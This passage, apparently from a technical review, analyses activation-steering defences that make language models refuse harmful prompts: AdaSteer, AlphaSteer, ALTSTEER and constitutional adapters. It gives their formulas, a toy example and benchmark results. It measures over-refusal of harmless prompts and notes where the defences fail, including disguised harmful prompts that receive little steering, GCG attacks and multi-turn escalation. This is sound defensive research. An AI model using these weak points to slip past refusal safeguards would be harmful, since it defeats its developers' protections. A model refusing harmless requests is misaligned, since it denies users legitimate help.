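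λ_R = w_R·(position along d_R) + b_R

λ_H = w_H·(position along d_H) + b_H

They fit the first line to the strengths that made the model refuse harmful prompts, and the second to the strengths that made it answer harmless prompts it had wrongly refused. The first strength multiplies d_R. The second multiplies a "compliance" vector, which the published formula defines as d_R(d_R·d_H). Both vectors therefore lie along the same line, and the whole change is

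x′ = x + [λ_R + λ_H(d_R·d_H)]d_R

In other words, the method steers along one refusal direction, with a net strength that depends on two measurements.

The intervention spares harmless prompts mainly because of the second measurement, λ_H. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average λ_R was nearly the same for harmless prompts (0.08 to 0.09) and prompts with GCG attack strings (0.08), but λ_H was 0.22 to 0.32 for harmless prompts and 0.01 for GCG prompts. When the researchers removed the compliance vector, the share of harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 97.8% to 74.4%.

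With the full method, compliance on two over-refusal tests (XSTest and OKTest) rose from 94.4% to 97.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.3% to 92.8% for Gemma-2-9B, but fell from 95.0% to 91.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The method can reduce over-refusal because it sometimes pushes the model towards answering.

A small error in measuring a prompt's position causes only a small error in steering strength, which is an advantage over turning steering fully on or off. But almost every prompt is steered at least slightly, and the strength has no upper limit because it follows a straight line. A prompt unlike any used to fit the lines could be steered strongly in either direction. This may have happened when *ALTSTEER* tested AdaSteer on maths, which Zhao and colleagues had not done. GSM8K accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 71.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, but from 82.9% to 7.4% on Qwen2.5-7B.

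### AlphaSteer: a change that vanishes on harmless prompts

Sheng and colleagues add λΔx to the stream, where Δ is a matrix that they compute for each layer. Let the columns of B be the activations from a sample of harmless prompts, and the columns of M those from harmful ones. They want

ΔB = 0 and ΔM ≈ R

where every column of R is the same refusal vector r. The first condition requires each row of Δ to be at right angles to every harmless activation in the sample. The set of all vectors with this property is the null space of B (strictly, its left null space).

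To find it, they compute the eigenvectors of BBᵀ. If u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then

‖Bᵀu‖² = uᵀBBᵀu = 0

so Bᵀu = 0, and u is in the null space. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto the null space, and PB = U(UᵀB) = 0. Any matrix of the form Δ = KP therefore meets the first condition, whatever K is:

ΔB = KPB = 0

This leaves K free for the second condition. The researchers choose the K that minimises ‖KPM − R‖² + a‖KP‖², where the second term discourages overfitting. The solution is

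K = RMᵀP(PMMᵀP + aP)⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when none exists. Because all the columns of R are copies of r, the result always has the form Δ = rgᵀ for some vector g. AlphaSteer therefore also adds a fixed refusal vector, with strength s(x) = λ(g·x).

Take a stream with just two dimensions and a sample of two harmless prompts at (2, 1) and (4, 2). Then BBᵀ has rows (20, 10) and (10, 5). Its eigenvalues are 25 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is (1, −2)/√5. Suppose the only harmful training prompt is at (3, −1). With a = 0 and λ = 1, the solution is g = (1, −2)/5, so

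s(x) = (x₁ − 2x₂)/5

| Prompt | Activation | Strength s(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the sample | (2, 1) or (4, 2) | 0 |
| Harmful, used for fitting | (3, −1) | 1 |
| New harmless prompt close to the sample | (3, 1.4) | 0.04 |
| New harmless prompt of another kind, such as maths | (4, 0.5) | 0.6 |
| Harmful prompt disguised as a harmless one | (5, 2.3) | 0.08 |

The guarantee covers only the sample. The new maths prompt receives more than half of the full refusal vector, and the disguised harmful prompt receives almost none. Adding the maths prompt to the sample doesn't solve the problem here, because (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) span the plane. Only the zero vector is then at right angles to both, so Δ must be zero and the method does nothing.

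Real streams have thousands of dimensions, but a large and varied harmless sample will still use nearly all of them a little. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so the condition holds only approximately. The average of ‖Px‖² over N harmless prompts equals the sum of those eigenvalues divided by N. Treating more of them as zero gives the method more directions in which to steer harmful prompts, but also lets more steering reach harmless ones.

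Their results are good. The cells give percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in that order.

| Steering | Attacks blocked | XSTest answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 / 21 / 25 | 92 / 97 / 82 | 45 / 67 / 44 | 81 / 96 / 79 |
| Same refusal vector for every prompt | 100 / 100 / 99 | 4 / 72 / 6 | 37 / 2 / 0 | 65 / 1 / 0 |
| CAST | 81 / 67 / 73 | 90 / 94 / 76 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
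| AlphaSteer | 92 / 97 / 98 | 91 / 96 / 79 | 46 / 65 / 43 | 84 / 95 / 79 |

The second row uses the same refusal vector without the constraint, which shows how much the constraint matters. CAST would have looked almost harmless on XSTest alone.

Other teams have had less success. AlphaSteer preserved only 74% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to Canesse and colleagues' harmless neighbours, perhaps because AlphaSteer's harmless sample contained few such prompts. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026, *Constitutional Adapters*) tried more sophisticated steering methods, citing AlphaSteer, and found no consistent improvement over a plain refusal direction.

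### ALTSTEER: offering an alternative

*ALTSTEER* changes what happens after the switch comes on. It computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction at each layer, averages over layers, and steers if the average is positive. The switch therefore tests whether the model's activations already point towards refusal, rather than whether the prompt is harmful.

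Two vectors then shape the answer. One is the refusal direction. The other is the difference between refusals that explain the problem and suggest a safe alternative and refusals that consist of one bare sentence, with any component along the refusal direction removed. Their strengths change as the model writes token i of at most T = 512:

refusal strength = 1.5(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = 1.0(1 + √(i/T))

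For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength has halved to 0.75 by token 128, and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5. The answer is meant to start as a refusal and become more constructive.

On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of Llama's responses that both refused and offered an alternative rose from 12.9% to 79.0%. The total share of refusals hardly changed, so the method mainly changes the form of refusals and does not defend against attacks that already get past the model. It also made responses that offer an alternative less safe. Over four sets of harmful requests, these responses rose from 24.5% to 74.6% of the total, and the share of them that were unsafe rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Unsafe responses that offered an alternative therefore rose from about 2% of harmful requests to 13%. Qwen2.5-7B already offered alternatives in 90% of its responses, and the method brought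 no overall improvement.

The method had little effect on harmless requests. Llama answered 93.6% of XSTest prompts with and without it, and its GSM8K score fell from 74.6% to 74.3%. The share of XSTest prompts that Qwen answered fell from 96.8% to 95.2%.

In a separate test on Llama, the switch caught 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that triggered it were harmful. About 39% of the test prompts were harmful, which implies a false alarm on about 2% of the harmless ones. A version that read only one layer would have had false alarms on about 20%. But harmful requests may be much rarer in ordinary use. If they made up 1% of 10,000 requests, the better switch would catch about 77 harmful requests and also come on for about 210 harmless ones. If one of those 210 was a question about a Python process, the user might get an explanation and a suggestion, which is better than a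 flat refusal but doesn't answer the question.

### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja first tried training on harmful requests, but the results generalised poorly to new attacks, so they trained the constitutional adapters without such requests. They used Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, to write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. They made a second set of similar size from a handbook on careful work that contains no ethical advice. For each set, they then trained an adapter, a small add-on, to predict the text while the model's own weights stayed frozen.

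They tested two kinds of add-on. A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to the output matrix of each attention block, which amounts to a weight edit with adjustable strength. A "ReLU steer" is a runtime intervention that adds

f(x) = ReLU(w·x + b)v

to the stream at every layer and token, with w, b and v all learned. It adds nothing when w·x + b is negative. The constitutional adapter is the difference between the two trained add-ons, which for the ReLU steer means

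x′ = x + α[f_constitution(x) − f_control(x)]

The subtraction is meant to remove what the two sets of text share, such as their tone and format, and keep the ethical content.

At the default strength, α = 1, the adapters raised refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard by 10 to 18 percentage points on Qwen3.5-4B. A plain refusal direction caused a similar increase. One likely reason is that nothing in the training process trains the ReLU to output zero on harmless requests, and the training penalizes layers where the ReLU outputs zero throughout a document. The intervention's strength varies with the prompt, but not specifically with whether the prompt is harmful.

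The add-ons hardly changed scores on MMLU and GSM8K but lowered them on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and on a test of tool use. For the ReLU steer, subtracting the control add-on substantially reduced this loss, though by how much varied between training runs. The defence also varied between runs of the same recipe. Against one type of attack, three runs raised the share of attacks blocked by 12, 30 and 51 percentage points.

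Low-rank adapters trained directly on the chat model often made it refuse programming tasks, but it was more likely to comply when the adapters were trained on the base model and then moved to the chat model.

An operator can also lower α for most users and raise it when a session looks suspicious. Lowet and Kurzeja found that defence and over-refusal both rose fairly smoothly as α increased. In conversations where an attacker escalates over many turns, the difference between the low-rank adapters gave a better tradeoff than the plain refusal direction at every strength they tested.

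### Could the same idea work on selected units?

A switch is easy to attach to a head or neuron. Let g(x) be 1 when the prompt looks harmful and 0 otherwise. A developer who wants to scale a unit by α can multiply its output by

1 + g(x)(α − 1)

which leaves the unit alone on any prompt that does not trigger the switch.

The null-space constraint can also apply to a head. Replace the head's output h with h + hD, where D is a matrix chosen so that hD = 0 for harmless prompts. The head then writes

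(h + hD)W = h[(I + D)W]

to the stream, where I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side is an ordinary weight edit. A switch needs extra code while the model runs, but this edit could act differently on harmful and harmless prompts without any. Separate factors for each channel, as in ASGuard, can't do this unless the channels they change are silent on harmless prompts.

However, such a constraint leaves little room to intervene on a single unit. A varied sample of harmless prompts would probably use all 128 channels of a head in Llama-3.1-8B. For a single neuron, D is one number, which has to be zero unless the neuron is inactive on every harmless prompt. The constraint would work better on the combined outputs of many selected units in a layer.

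Obidov and colleagues' AttentionSwitch, described earlier, already combines prompt-dependent scaling with a choice of heads. *Don't Lose Focus* describes another method, SADI, which picks the individual channels of attention heads whose activations differ most between contrasting examples and amplifies them in proportion to their current values. This is the same as multiplying each value by a fixed factor, so on this description SADI depends on the prompt only as any scaling does. It selects channels by activation difference rather than causal attribution. Neither method uses a null-space constraint.

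Testing whether choosing units adds anything to a switch would require varying the units while keeping the switch fixed. Kasliwal and colleagues ran CAST alongside their weight edit, but that compares a conditional change to whole layers with an unconditional change to selected channels. A cleaner experiment would use the same switch, making the same decisions on the same prompts, with three interventions: steering the whole stream, scaling the attributed units, and scaling random units that match the attributed ones in number in each layer. The researcher would set the strengths to give all three the same refusal rate on harmful prompts, then compare their effects on harmless ones.

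The comparison should focus on false alarms, the harmless prompts that turn the switch on. When the switch stays off, all three models are identical to the original, so including the other harmless prompts only shrinks the measured difference. Suppose the switch comes on for 100 of 5,000 harmless prompts, and the model refuses 90 of those with whole-stream steering but 50 with attributed units. The difference is 40 percentage points among the 100 false alarms, but 0.8 points over all 5,000 prompts. Because each false alarm would do so much less damage with attributed units, the developer could use a more sensitive switch, which would catch more harmful requests.

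The researcher should also repeat the experiment with the switch always on. Intervening on attributed units might spare most harmless prompts in that test but not the false alarms, since a harmless prompt that wrongly triggers the switch may activate the same units as a harmful one. In that case, choosing units by attribution would help a developer who has no switch but add little for one who does.
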